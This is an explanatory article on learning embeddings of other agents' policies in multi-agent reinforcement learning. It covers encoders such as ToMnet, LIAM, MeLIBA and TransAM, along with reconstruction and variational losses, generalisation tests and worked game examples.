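# Learning Embeddings of Other Agents' Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

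## What a policy embedding is and how it is used

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and the value of an action depends on what the others do. A wrestler, for example, needs different plans for an opponent who charges and one who waits. A policy embedding is a short vector of numbers, computed from a record of play, that is meant to summarise how another agent behaves. The learning agent takes this vector as an extra input so that it can adapt its behaviour to different opponents or partners. Researchers classify this work as agent modelling or opponent modelling, and also as ad hoc teamwork when the agent has to cooperate with teammates it does not know.

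### The setting

The usual formal model is the partially observable stochastic game. At each time step, every agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the environment's state, and chooses an action. The agents' actions together determine, with some randomness, the next state and each agent's reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. An episode is one complete run of the game, and an agent's trajectory is the sequence of its observations and actions during an episode. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted.

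Level-based foraging, a common test game, illustrates partial observation. Two agents move around a grid of 20 by 20 cells and collect food. Agents and food have levels, and the level of some food is too high for one agent, so both must stand next to it and lift together. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) uses a version in which the learning agent perceives only what lies within four cells of it in each direction, so it cannot see what its partner does beyond that range.

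Only one agent learns. It is the ego agent, and the others are the modelled agents. Their policies are fixed: a programmer wrote them by hand, or an earlier round of reinforcement learning produced them. Papoudakis and colleagues assume a training population of $K$ such policies. At the start of each episode the environment draws one of them, each with equal probability, and keeps it until the episode ends. The ego agent never learns the index $k$ of the policy it is facing. Its own policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, should maximise the average return over the draw:

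$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{k \sim \text{Uniform}(1,\dots,K)} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \, r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $H$ is the length of the episode, $r_{t+1}$ is the ego agent's reward after its action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. If there are several modelled agents, the notation treats them as one agent with a joint observation and a joint action.

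With $K = 1$ there would be nothing to model. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, spell out why. An opponent whose policy $\pi^o$ never changes is just another source of randomness in the environment, and one can average over its actions $o$ to get ordinary single-agent dynamics:

$$T(s,a,s') = \sum_o \pi^o(o \mid s)\, T^M(s,a,o,s')$$

where $T^M$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ from $s$ when the ego agent does $a$ and the opponent does $o$. Standard reinforcement learning then suffices. With $K$ policies there are $K$ such environments, which may look identical at the first step, and the ego agent has to work out which one it is in.

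### Why one response is not enough

Suppose an ego agent plays ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its opponent is drawn with equal probability from a population of two, one that always plays rock and one that always plays scissors. The best fixed response is to play rock in every round, which draws all ten rounds against the rock player and wins all ten against the scissors player, for an average return of 5. An ego agent that remembers the first round can do better. It opens with rock, sees what the other player did, and then plays paper against the rock player or rock against the scissors player. Its return is 9 against the rock player and 10 against the scissors player, or 9.5 on average. It falls half a point short of the maximum average of 10 because it draws the first round against the rock player, before it knows which opponent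 it is facing.

Real gaps tend to be smaller. He et al. built a small soccer game on a 6 by 9 grid, with a scripted opponent that either attacks or only guards its goal. A network trained only against the defender earned an average reward of 0.504 against it, but −0.272 against the attacker. A network trained only against the attacker earned 0.897 against the attacker and still got 0.480 against the defender. A network trained against a random mix of the two, with no separate information about the opponent, earned 0.811 against the attacker. Adding a description of the opponent's past play raised that to 0.875, with almost no loss against the defender. Conditioning on the opponent therefore recovered about three quarters of the reward that mixed training had lost against the attacker, but that loss was modest. The possible gain depends on how much the best responses to different opponents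 differ.

In cooperative games, partners may differ in skill as much as in intention. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make soup together. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served, and the ego agent had an extra action that assigned the partner to one task or the other. Two kitchens can look the same but require opposite assignments, because the observation doesn't include the partner's speeds and the ego agent can infer them only from the history of play.

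### From trajectory to action

The encoder is a neural network that turns a trajectory $\tau$ into an embedding $z$. The ego policy then takes the embedding as input along with the current observation, so $\pi_\theta(a \mid o_t)$ becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid o_t, z)$. Most designs also have a decoder, another network that uses the embedding to predict a training target, typically the modelled agent's actions. The decoder serves to train the encoder, and the ego agent does not need it during play.

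Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, the paper from which much of this literature descends, used about the simplest encoder possible. A small network maps each pair of observation and action to a vector, and the embedding is the average of those vectors over the episode:

$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(o_t, a_t)$$

One of their test games is RoboSumo, a physics simulation in which four-legged robots wrestle. Each observation has 120 numbers and each action has 8, so a full episode of 500 steps contains 64,000 numbers. The encoder reduces them to 100. In a simpler communication game, an embedding of 5 numbers was enough for good performance. The average discards the order of events, but later encoders keep it. LIAM (Local Information Agent Modelling), a method by Papoudakis and colleagues, uses a recurrent network, which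 carries a memory from step to step. In *TransAM*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and feed it the ego agent's rewards, actions and observations as a sequence of tokens. They use sequences because two different policies may be indistinguishable on a single step.

The learning agent's policy usually takes the observation concatenated with the embedding as input, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to train it. The objective stays the same, but the policy can now specialise for different regions of the embedding space.

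Methods also differ in when the embedding becomes available. Grover and colleagues compute it from an earlier episode, so the ego agent has it from the first step, but this requires knowing that the current opponent is the one from that episode. LIAM computes the embedding from the current episode and updates it at every step. It starts as roughly an average over the population and becomes more specific as evidence comes in, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. LIAM therefore doesn't need to match the opponent to an earlier record, but the ego agent has little information about the opponent early in each episode.

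### Training the encoder before or alongside the ego policy

Grover and colleagues first record games among the members of the population, train the encoder on the recordings, and then train an ego agent that uses it. In *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-context Learning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2024) argue for working from recorded data because they consider learning opponent models during live play impractical and inefficient. LIAM and TransAM instead train the encoder and ego policy together, starting both from random parameters and using the same episodes.

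Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, describe one way joint training can fail. Their opponent model outputs a map of where the opponent is probably heading, which is not quite an embedding but feeds the ego network in the same way. When both networks started from scratch, the early maps were indistinguishable from noise, and the ego network's weights on that input fell to nearly zero and rarely recovered, even after the maps became good. Petran and Edelkamp therefore train the opponent model first, on games between scripted agents.

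This observation comes from preliminary runs with one architecture, and LIAM and TransAM evidently do learn to use embeddings that begin as noise. The way the encoder is trained may help explain the difference. Papoudakis and colleagues train the encoder only on its own prediction task, not on the policy's loss, and they found that task stable enough to allow a higher learning rate than the reinforcement learning. If the encoder improves quickly, the policy has less time to learn to act without the embedding. None of these papers tests this explanation directly.

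Pre-training has its own weakness because the recordings only show how the population's members play one another. They may play differently against the new ego agent, whose style was not in the encoder's training data. Grover and colleagues suspected this was why their agents did better with embeddings from the old recordings than with embeddings from live play.

### Access to the modelled agent's observations and actions

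The other agent's observations and actions are the most direct evidence about its policy, but they are often unavailable. Methods fall into three groups by how much of this evidence they need.

- **In training and in play.** The encoder reads the modelled agent's own trajectory. The method of Grover and colleagues works this way. So do the reference agents that other papers train to estimate the best achievable result: Papoudakis and colleagues compare LIAM with a version that has the modelled agent's trajectory throughout, and Wallace and colleagues have a similar "oracle".
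- **In training only.** The encoder reads the ego agent's trajectory, and the modelled agent's observations and actions serve as the decoder's targets. After training the decoder goes, and with it the need for that data. LIAM and TransAM belong here, as does the team-modelling method of Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, in which the learning algorithm may control several members of a team.
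- **Never.** Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train their encoder, CLAM, on the ego agent's observations and nothing else. Their motivating case is a human partner: it is hard to record what a person sees, even in the laboratory phase.

The middle arrangement is easy to justify if training happens in a simulator, where every agent's data is available, but it changes what the embedding represents. When an encoder reads the ego agent's trajectory instead of the modelled agent's, the embedding mixes the modelled agent's policy with the situation the two agents were in. Papoudakis and colleagues want the embedding to carry both. They also note that if the modelled agent's actions do not affect what the ego agent observes, the encoder can only learn an average over the population.

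Embeddings can be ambiguous even short of that limit. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that when the most revealing parts of a partner's behaviour happen out of view, partners with different habits produce similar local observations, and their embeddings overlap. Their remedy also uses extra information during training. A teacher encoder receives both agents' views, and a student encoder, which has only the local view, learns to match the teacher's output. They use the resulting model to generate artificial training partners, not to inform the ego agent during play, but any encoder with a restricted view faces the same ambiguity.

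### Weak and strong generalisation

An embedding is of little use if it works only for recorded games. Grover and colleagues use an agent-interaction graph to describe the options for how far it should generalize beyond them. Each node is an agent, and an edge between two nodes means the data contain episodes in which those two agents played each other.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both in the training population. Each has played several other members, but they have never played each other. Weak generalisation means that the encoder gives useful embeddings for a match between Alice and Bob. This test adds an edge to the training graph but no nodes. Now suppose Charlie and Davis were not in the training population. Charlie plays a few episodes with Alice, and Davis plays a few with Bob. Strong generalisation means that the encoder, without further training, gives useful embeddings for a match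 between Charlie and Davis. This test adds both nodes and edges to the graph.

The graph matters because episodes in a tournament are not independent samples. If Alice regularly beats Bob and Bob regularly beats Charlie, a model can guess the result of Alice against Charlie without having learned anything general about wrestling. A random split of episodes into training and test sets would not reveal this problem. In RoboSumo, all 25 agents had played one another. Grover and colleagues tested weak generalisation by training on about 60 per cent of the pairings. They tested strong generalisation by training on 15 agents and holding out five for validation and five for the final test.

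These terms vary across papers. *Evaluating Generalization in Multiagent Systems using Agent-Interaction Graphs* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018), a companion abstract, calls the match between Alice and Bob "intermediate" generalisation and reserves "weak" for new episodes between agents that have already met. This easiest case is common in practice. For instance, the main comparison of returns in the LIAM paper tests the ego agent with the same ten policies it trained with. Strong generalisation, as defined on the graph, still allows a few episodes with the new agents before the test, whereas an ego agent that builds its embedding within the episode starts with no record of an agent it hasn't met.

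### What to train the embedding for

Before learned embeddings, researchers chose by hand which features of an opponent to give an agent. The soccer agent of He and colleagues received how often the opponent made each type of move, the opponent's latest move and action, and how often the agent had lost the ball to the opponent. Their quiz agent received the opponent's error rate and the average point at which it buzzed in. A network then learned a representation from these features, but someone who knew the game had to choose them, and would have to do so again for each new game.

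Learning the embedding from trajectories removes that work, but the encoder then needs a training objective. In LIAM and TransAM, the objective is to reconstruct behaviour, so a good embedding is one from which a decoder can predict what the modelled agent does, and perhaps what it observes. CLAM instead trains the encoder to tell interactions apart, by giving similar embeddings to two pieces of one episode and different embeddings to pieces of different episodes. Grover and colleagues use a hybrid loss that combines imitation with telling agents apart. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later compared that hybrid with a purely contrastive encoder in small poker games.

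Both aims can preserve details that make no difference to the ego agent. If two wrestlers differ only in how they circle before an attack, and the same defence works against both, an embedding that reproduces or identifies them still has to encode the circling. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) therefore train one embedding to be informative about the ego agent's future rewards. They also doubt that any single target is right for every game, because only the opponent's next move matters in rock-paper-scissors, while a chess player must also think about later positions. Their method, MIX, learns how to weight embeddings trained for different targets.

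Mon-Williams and colleagues skip the separate training. Their ego agent is an ordinary recurrent network that learns only from the task reward, and they look for a model of the partner in its memory afterwards.

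## Learning embeddings by reconstructing behaviour

The case for reconstruction starts with He and colleagues, who showed that a fixed opponent's policy affects the ego agent's dynamics only through the probability of each action in each state. An ego agent that knew those probabilities and the rules of the game could work out its best response, and knowing more about the opponent would not improve that response. So if a decoder can recover the opponent's policy from an embedding, the embedding has kept everything about it that the ego agent could use.

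Reconstructing behaviour is also practical because every recorded step supplies an action to predict. Rewards can be rare, and in level-based foraging they arrive only when an agent picks up food, but imitation doesn't need them. The method of Grover and colleagues needs only recordings of an agent's observations and actions, not access to its internals. The embedding also isn't tied to one task, and they used the same kind to cluster agents, predict who would win a match and train new opponents.

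The decoder should reproduce an agent's behaviour rather than its network's weights. Wang and colleagues try both targets in their poker study, using two encoders that read the weights of an agent's network, each paired with its own decoder. The first decoder tries to rebuild the weights. The second also outputs a network, but its loss compares the action probabilities of the original and rebuilt networks at randomly chosen points in the game, so networks that play alike count as the same. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game with 12 decision situations, neither embedding predicted an agent's winnings better than the population average did, while embeddings computed from actual play did much better. A behavioural target doesn't seem to be enough when the encoder's input is as hard to interpret as raw weights.

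### The conditional imitation loss

Grover and colleagues start from behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. With a whole population to imitate, there are two obvious ways to do this. One network per agent needs many episodes of each agent, and what it learns about one doesn't carry over to the next. A single network for everybody has plenty of data but can only imitate the average agent. Their compromise is a single network that takes an embedding of the agent as a second input:

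$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\; \mathbb{E}_{e_1 \neq e_2 \,\in\, E_k}\left[\sum_{(o,a)\,\in\, e_1} \log \pi_\phi\big(a \mid o,\, z(e_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of recorded episodes of agent $k$, $z(e_2)$ is the embedding of episode $e_2$, and $\pi_\phi$ is the decoder. Each training step uses two episodes from one agent. The encoder computes an embedding from the second episode. The decoder receives that embedding together with each observation from the first episode, and its score is the log-probability it assigns to the action the agent actually took. Both networks are then adjusted to raise the score. The encoder has no target of its own, so it learns from the decoder's errors, which propagate back through the embedding.

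The two episodes must differ because otherwise the embedding could simply record details of the episode being predicted. For example, it could record that the robot drifted left during that match, which would improve the decoder's predictions without capturing more about how the robot usually fights. Details specific to one episode don't help to predict another, so the loss falls only if the embedding captures something common to both. In the recordings of Grover and colleagues, the two episodes may also involve different opponents, which discourages the encoder from describing the opponent instead of the agent.

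The encoder is the averaging network from the previous section, with two hidden layers of 100 units. It processes each observation together with the action that followed, which matters because a policy is a relation between the two. An encoder that averaged a poker player's cards and bets separately would capture how often the player bets and how good its cards are, but not whether it bets on the good ones. A network that processes the pairs together can have a unit that responds to "bet with a weak card", and the average of that unit over an episode is the player's bluffing rate. Averaging works for episodes of any length, but it discards order, so it misses habits such as retaliating two moves after an attack, unless the observation contains the earlier move. Grover and colleagues leave policies with memory to future work.

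### How much an embedding can lower the loss

Take two poker players who face the same decision again and again. The bold one bets 80 per cent of the time, the cautious one 20 per cent, and each supplies half the data. A decoder without an embedding can do no better than predict a bet with probability one half, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats per action. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) A decoder that knows which player it is dealing with predicts 80 or 20 per cent, and its loss is

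$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.500.$$

The remaining 0.500 comes from the players' own randomness, and no knowledge of their policies can remove it.

A real encoder has to infer the player from limited evidence. Suppose it has read only one decision from another episode, a bet. The player is then the bold one with probability 0.8, and the chance of another bet is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The best average loss is 0.627. With five earlier decisions it falls to 0.538, which achieves about 80 per cent of the possible improvement.

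| What the embedding is computed from | Best loss (nats per action) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.693 |
| One decision from another episode | 0.627 |
| Five decisions from another episode | 0.538 |
| The player's identity | 0.500 |
| The decision to be predicted | 0 |

The last row shows what goes wrong if the two episodes are the same. The encoder can copy the actions to be predicted into the embedding and reach a lower loss than even full knowledge of the policy would allow.

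In general, write $A$ for the action, $O$ for the observation, $K$ for the agent's identity and $Z$ for the embedding of another episode. Then the best possible improvement is

$$H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O, Z) = I(A; Z \mid O) \;\le\; I(A; K \mid O),$$

where $H$ is the average uncertainty and $I$ the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because the second episode is informative about actions in the first only through the identity of the agent. In the example the right-hand side is $0.693 - 0.500 = 0.193$.

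If all agents act alike on the observations in the recordings, the right-hand side is zero and the encoder has nothing to learn. This is harmless as long as the ego agent's games produce similar observations. But if two players differ only in how they play a hand that never came up in the recordings, the encoder will give them the same embedding. An ego agent that steers the game towards that hand then can't use the embedding to tell them apart. The second encoder of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem by sampling situations at random, but it requires access to the agent's network.

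The loss would also reach its minimum if the encoder gave each training agent an arbitrary number and the decoder memorised one policy per number. Such an embedding would describe nothing about the agents and would fail on any new one. A large training population and a small decoder make memorising harder, but only testing on new agents can rule it out.

### Character embeddings in Machine Theory of Mind

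Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, ran such a test. Their system, ToMnet, is a pure observer. It watches single agents move around a grid of 11 by 11 cells with walls and coloured objects, and predicts what they will do, but it never acts itself. It has three parts:

- The character net turns each past episode of an agent into a vector and adds the vectors up.
- The mental-state net reads the current episode so far.
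- The prediction net combines both with the current state and outputs the probability of each next action. In most of the experiments it also predicts which object the agent will consume and where it will spend its time.

In the simplest experiment the agents ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed random probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how lopsided they tend to be. Here the best possible prediction is known. After $N$ observed actions, of which $n_a$ were action $a$, the probability that the next one is $a$ is

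$$\frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, where most agents repeat a single action, observing one step to the left raises the probability of another from 0.20 to 0.96. With $\alpha = 3$, where behaviour is much more mixed, the same observation raises it only to 0.25. ToMnet's predictions were close to these values. Its two-number embedding arranged the agents by which action they had taken most and how often, and the formula uses only those counts. A sum over episodes suits this task better than an average, because an average would not show whether the evidence came from one episode or ten.

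A harder experiment used agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some saw the cells around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. On the new agents, the loss for predicting actions was 1.12 without either embedding, 0.86 with the character embedding and 0.73 with both. By the reasoning above, the drop of 0.26 from adding the character embedding is a rough estimate of how much information an agent's past episodes provide about its next action. When they shuffled the character embeddings between agents, the loss rose to 1.62, about the same as guessing uniformly among five actions.

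With the character embedding, ToMnet's loss was 0.84 on the training agents, hardly better than the 0.86 on new ones, so it had not simply memorised a policy for each agent. However, the new agents were similar to the training agents. They belonged to the same three kinds, had the same four possible favourite objects, and differed in the random starting point of their training.

The blind agents each had a favourite object, but they could not see objects, so the preference never affected their movements and ToMnet could not infer it. In a version of ToMnet whose embeddings also express uncertainty, the part of the embedding that recorded other agents' favourite objects stayed at its default value for the blind agents.

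Training a model to predict behaviour can also force it to represent things that nobody labelled. In one maze, objects occasionally swapped places when the agent reached a certain point, sometimes outside its field of view. ToMnet's input covered the whole maze, including swaps the agent had missed. It still predicted that agents would change course after a nearby swap and much less after a distant one, although the cutoff in its predictions was less sharp than the edge of the agents' actual field of view. The pattern was much the same when the training data contained no swaps. To predict behaviour well, ToMnet had to separate the information in its input from the information available to the agent, which supports the view that a network trained to reproduce behaviour will learn the causes of that behaviour.

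### LIAM: reconstructing what the ego agent cannot see

Unlike the encoders of Grover and of Rabinowitz, LIAM's reads only the ego agent's record. With superscript 1 for the ego agent and −1 for the modelled agent, Papoudakis and colleagues define the embedding and the loss as

$$z_t = f_w\big(o^1_{1:t},\, a^1_{1:t-1}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big\|f^o_u(z_t) - o^{-1}_t\big\|^2 - \log f^\pi_u\big(a^{-1}_t \mid z_t\big)\Big].$$

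The encoder $f_w$ is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that updates $z_t$ at every step from the ego agent's latest observation and previous action. The decoder's two outputs are $f^o_u$, which predicts the modelled agent's current observation, and $f^\pi_u$, which gives a probability for each action that agent might take. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the predicted observation, and the second is the same log-probability score as in behavioural cloning.

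LIAM predicts the modelled agent's observations and actions at the same moment of the same episode that it encodes. The encoder never receives these observations and actions, so it has to infer them from their effects on what the ego agent observes. LIAM's decoder receives only the embedding, whereas the decoder of Grover and colleagues also receives the modelled agent's observation. LIAM's embedding must therefore describe the modelled agent's current situation as well as its habits.

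One of the test games, double speaker-listener, shows why this can be useful. Two agents each have a colour and must walk to the landmark of that colour. Each sees only the other's colour, so each has to send messages and interpret the ones it receives. Different partners use different messages for the same colour. The partner's observation includes the ego agent's colour, so an encoder that learns to reconstruct this observation learns to infer the colour that the ego agent can't see. In one episode that Papoudakis and colleagues followed step by step, the decoder at first favoured no colour, then predicted the wrong one, and later predicted the right one.

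The gradient of the policy's loss stops at the embedding, so the ego agent's rewards affect what the embedding contains only indirectly, because a better policy leads to different episodes.

Papoudakis and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, in double speaker-listener. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the partner's actions or only the partner's observations. They also fell when the encoder lost either the ego agent's observations or its actions. The actions matter here because they include the ego agent's messages, which the encoder needs in order to interpret the partner's reactions. The worst variant used no partner data, and its decoder predicted the ego agent's action and next observation instead.

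These results support reconstructing both observations and actions, but the choice of game favoured that conclusion. The ego agent needs to know its own colour to know where to go, but it can't see that colour, and the partner's observation contains it. Reconstructing observations would presumably help less in a game where the other agent's observation contains no such hidden information, and the paper has no ablation in such a game.

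### Variational encoders

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, replaces the single embedding with a probability distribution. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the embedding, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting bell curves. The loss gains a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\big[\log p(\tau^{-1} \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

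The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ lies from a prior $p$, usually a standard bell curve centred on zero. If $q$ equals $p$ for every input, the embedding carries no information. The KL term therefore penalises information in the embedding, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, built two methods on this loss. In the first, the encoder reads the opponent's trajectory, and training includes a triplet loss that separates opponents. In the second, a forerunner of LIAM, the encoder reads only the ego agent's observations, actions and rewards, plus a signal that the episode has ended. They motivate the second method with poker, where a player can't see the opponent's cards during play but can take a growing pot as a sign that the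 opponent has a strong hand or is bluffing. Unlike in LIAM, the gradient from the ego agent's rewards reaches this encoder.

Their decoder predicts only actions. The reason lies in how the probability of a trajectory splits up:

$$\log p(\tau^{-1} \mid z) = \sum_t \Big[\log p\big(a^{-1}_t \mid o^{-1}_t, z_t\big) + \log p\big(o^{-1}_t \mid s_{t-1}, a^1_{t-1}, a^{-1}_{t-1}\big)\Big]$$

The opponent's next observation depends on the previous state and on everyone's actions, but not on who the opponent is, so the second term doesn't involve $z$ and can be dropped. A year later, Papoudakis and colleagues deliberately gave up this argument in the variational version of LIAM. They point out that if the decoder receives the partner's previous observation, it can read the ego agent's colour from that observation, and the embedding doesn't need to contain it. They preferred a decoder that reconstructs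 less accurately but relies more on the embedding.

The weight $\beta$ on the KL term can easily be too high. In the betting example, an embedding that identifies the player carries $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. With a fixed prior, the KL term adds at least $0.693\,\beta$ to the loss for every action, while the prediction loss for that action falls by only 0.193. Identifying the player therefore lowers the total loss only if $\beta$ is below about 0.28, and at $\beta = 1$ the encoder minimises the loss by ignoring who is playing.

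Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, use a different prior in their method, MeLIBA. The prior at each step is the encoder's estimate from the previous step, so the KL term penalises changing the estimate but not keeping it. The penalty for identifying an opponent therefore arises mainly when the evidence comes in, while the agent benefits with every later action.

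Zintgraf and colleagues object mainly to how the policy of Papoudakis and Albrecht handles uncertainty. To act optimally, an ego agent has to take into account how sure it is about the opponent, but their policy receives only a random draw from the distribution. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors population, where one player always plays rock and the other always plays scissors, the best first move is rock, which earns 0.5 on average. An agent that draws one of the two opponents at random and treats the draw as certain will play paper half the time, which lowers its average to 0.25. MeLIBA's policy instead receives the mean and the variance, which together describe the whole distribution.

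MeLIBA also splits the embedding into a permanent part, for the type of agent, and a part that changes from step to step, for whatever the agent is keeping track of. This builds on ToMnet's division between character and mental state. The decoder is recurrent and predicts the other agent's actions for the rest of the episode. Zintgraf and colleagues tested the design on 13 rounds of the game of chicken. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 0 points and the other gets 8. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if both go straight, each loses 1. The three possible opponents swerve only after the ego agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. Each part of the embedding was a single number. The permanent number distinguished the three opponents within a step or two of their behaviour diverging, and the changing number represented the number of swerves.

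MeLIBA learned the optimal strategy, but the Papoudakis and Albrecht method did not. It is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the random draw, because that method also lacked a recurrent decoder and so could not represent an opponent who counts. A version of MeLIBA without a recurrent decoder also failed to learn the optimal strategy, although it still scored far better than the Papoudakis and Albrecht method. In a second game, in which two agents collect coins and take them to the bank of the right colour, all three methods scored between 10.0 and 10.2, so the random draw made no visible difference. An average policy that could not adapt scored 1.3.

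Papoudakis and colleagues found that the variational version of LIAM earned lower returns than the plain one. They believe the KL term was too restrictive and left less information in the embedding. The random draw can't have added noise to the ego policy's input, because the policy received the mean. The arithmetic for a fixed prior doesn't explain the result either, because the prior was the previous step's estimate, as in MeLIBA. They also tried lowering the weight on the KL term and replacing it with a different penalty, but found no important benefit over plain LIAM.

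Other researchers have had better results with a light penalty. Zintgraf and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and chose 0.05. Rabinowitz and colleagues raised the weight gradually from 0 to 0.01. Without the penalty, they could see no structure in the eight numbers of ToMnet's embeddings. With it, two of the numbers encoded which of the three kinds an agent belonged to, two encoded its favourite object, and the other four reverted to the prior. The embeddings also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one following walls on the left and the other following walls on the right.

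A small KL penalty can make embeddings much easier to interpret, and a variational encoder can give a policy the uncertainty estimates it needs. None of these papers shows that the penalty itself raises returns.

### TransAM: a transformer as the encoder

Wallace and colleagues keep LIAM's targets but replace its recurrent network, an LSTM, with a transformer. An LSTM compresses all its past inputs into one memory that it overwrites at each step. A transformer keeps the recent steps available separately, and self-attention computes how much each position in the sequence should draw on every other position. A revealing move from twenty steps ago can therefore influence the embedding directly.

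TransAM represents each step as three tokens, for the ego agent's last reward, last action and current observation. Four transformer blocks, each with four attention heads, process a window of recent steps and output a vector of 128 numbers for each token. The vector for the latest observation serves as the embedding. Wallace and colleagues tried adding the output vectors for rewards and actions to the embedding, but this helped only marginally.

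They tested their choices in cooperative navigation, where three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Returns in this game are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Version of TransAM | Return | Accuracy in predicting the others' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −48.76 | 85.72% |
| One combined token per step | −48.94 | 78.68% |
| Average of all output vectors as the embedding | −49.37 | 61.67% |
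| Decoder predicts actions only | −49.93 | 72.08% |

Averaging, which Grover and colleagues used, predicts actions poorly here. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because they averaged over a complete earlier episode, while TransAM has to infer what the other agents are doing now, which depends most on the latest steps. In the last row, as in LIAM's ablation, a decoder that predicts only actions gives lower returns than one that also reconstructs observations. All the differences in return are small, about 2 per cent at most, and Wallace and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

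In the last two rows, the version that averages predicts actions less accurately than the version with the action-only decoder, yet it earns a higher return. This suggests that the quality of an embedding depends on more than how well a decoder can predict actions from it.

### Objections to reconstruction

**The method needs the other agent's data.** Even LIAM and TransAM need it during training, which Ma and colleagues raise as an obstacle when the partners are human. LIAM's ablation suggests that the ego agent's own future is a poor substitute as a reconstruction target. The conditional imitation loss also requires knowing which episodes belong to the same agent, because it uses two of them. LIAM doesn't need this, because it reconstructs the current episode, but its decoder grows with the number of agents, since it has to output an observation and an action for each.

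**The other agent's actions may never affect what the ego agent observes.** In that case, the mutual information between the ego agent's record and the other agent's policy is zero, and a better network can't change that. The ego agent loses nothing by ignoring these hidden actions unless they affect its rewards. When they do, the rewards are evidence about the other agent's policy. LIAM's encoder doesn't receive rewards, but those of TransAM, MeLIBA and Papoudakis and Albrecht do. In Papoudakis and Albrecht's experiments, removing the rewards and the end-of-episode signal made little difference with familiar opponents, but it lowered returns with new ones in two of four games.

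The ego agent's own behaviour can also cause the problem. In the game of chicken, all three opponents go straight until the ego agent swerves, so an ego agent that never swerved would never learn which one it was facing. No reconstruction loss can make up for this. The ego policy has to learn that a move can be worth making for what it reveals. MeLIBA's policy learned this and swerved from the start.

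**Good predictions don't guarantee a good embedding.** *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (Kang and Narasimhan, 2026) studies encoders that read the earlier part of an episode and predict the next action. Such an encoder can reach a low error through shortcuts. An agent's last action often predicts its next one, and the encoder can recognise some agents by where they spend their time, without learning how they respond to what they see. The embedding then fails to separate agents when they visit the same places or use similar actions.

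Kang and Narasimhan's remedy removes the encoder. Each episode gets its own vector, which adjusts a shared network that maps states to actions, and gradient descent fits the vector to the episode's actions. Since the vector can only change how the network responds to states, it has to describe that response. On recordings of a simulated one-legged robot, a simple classifier could identify the policy from these vectors perfectly, even in the larger and harder data sets where the usual encoders got worse. On chess games the method did less well than the encoders, which could exploit players' repeated openings. Kang and Narasimhan tested whether the vectors distinguish recorded policies, but did not train an ego agent on them. Grover and colleagues draw the two episodes separately, which blocks the shortcut through the last action but not the one through places.

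**Much of what the decoder reproduces may be irrelevant.** The squared error in LIAM's loss weights every number in the observation equally. Papoudakis and colleagues see this as a serious limitation for images, where most pixels have nothing to do with the other agent, and suggest using a contrastive loss instead. Even with short observations, the balance between the observation and action terms depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies their squared error by 10,000 but leaves the action term unchanged.

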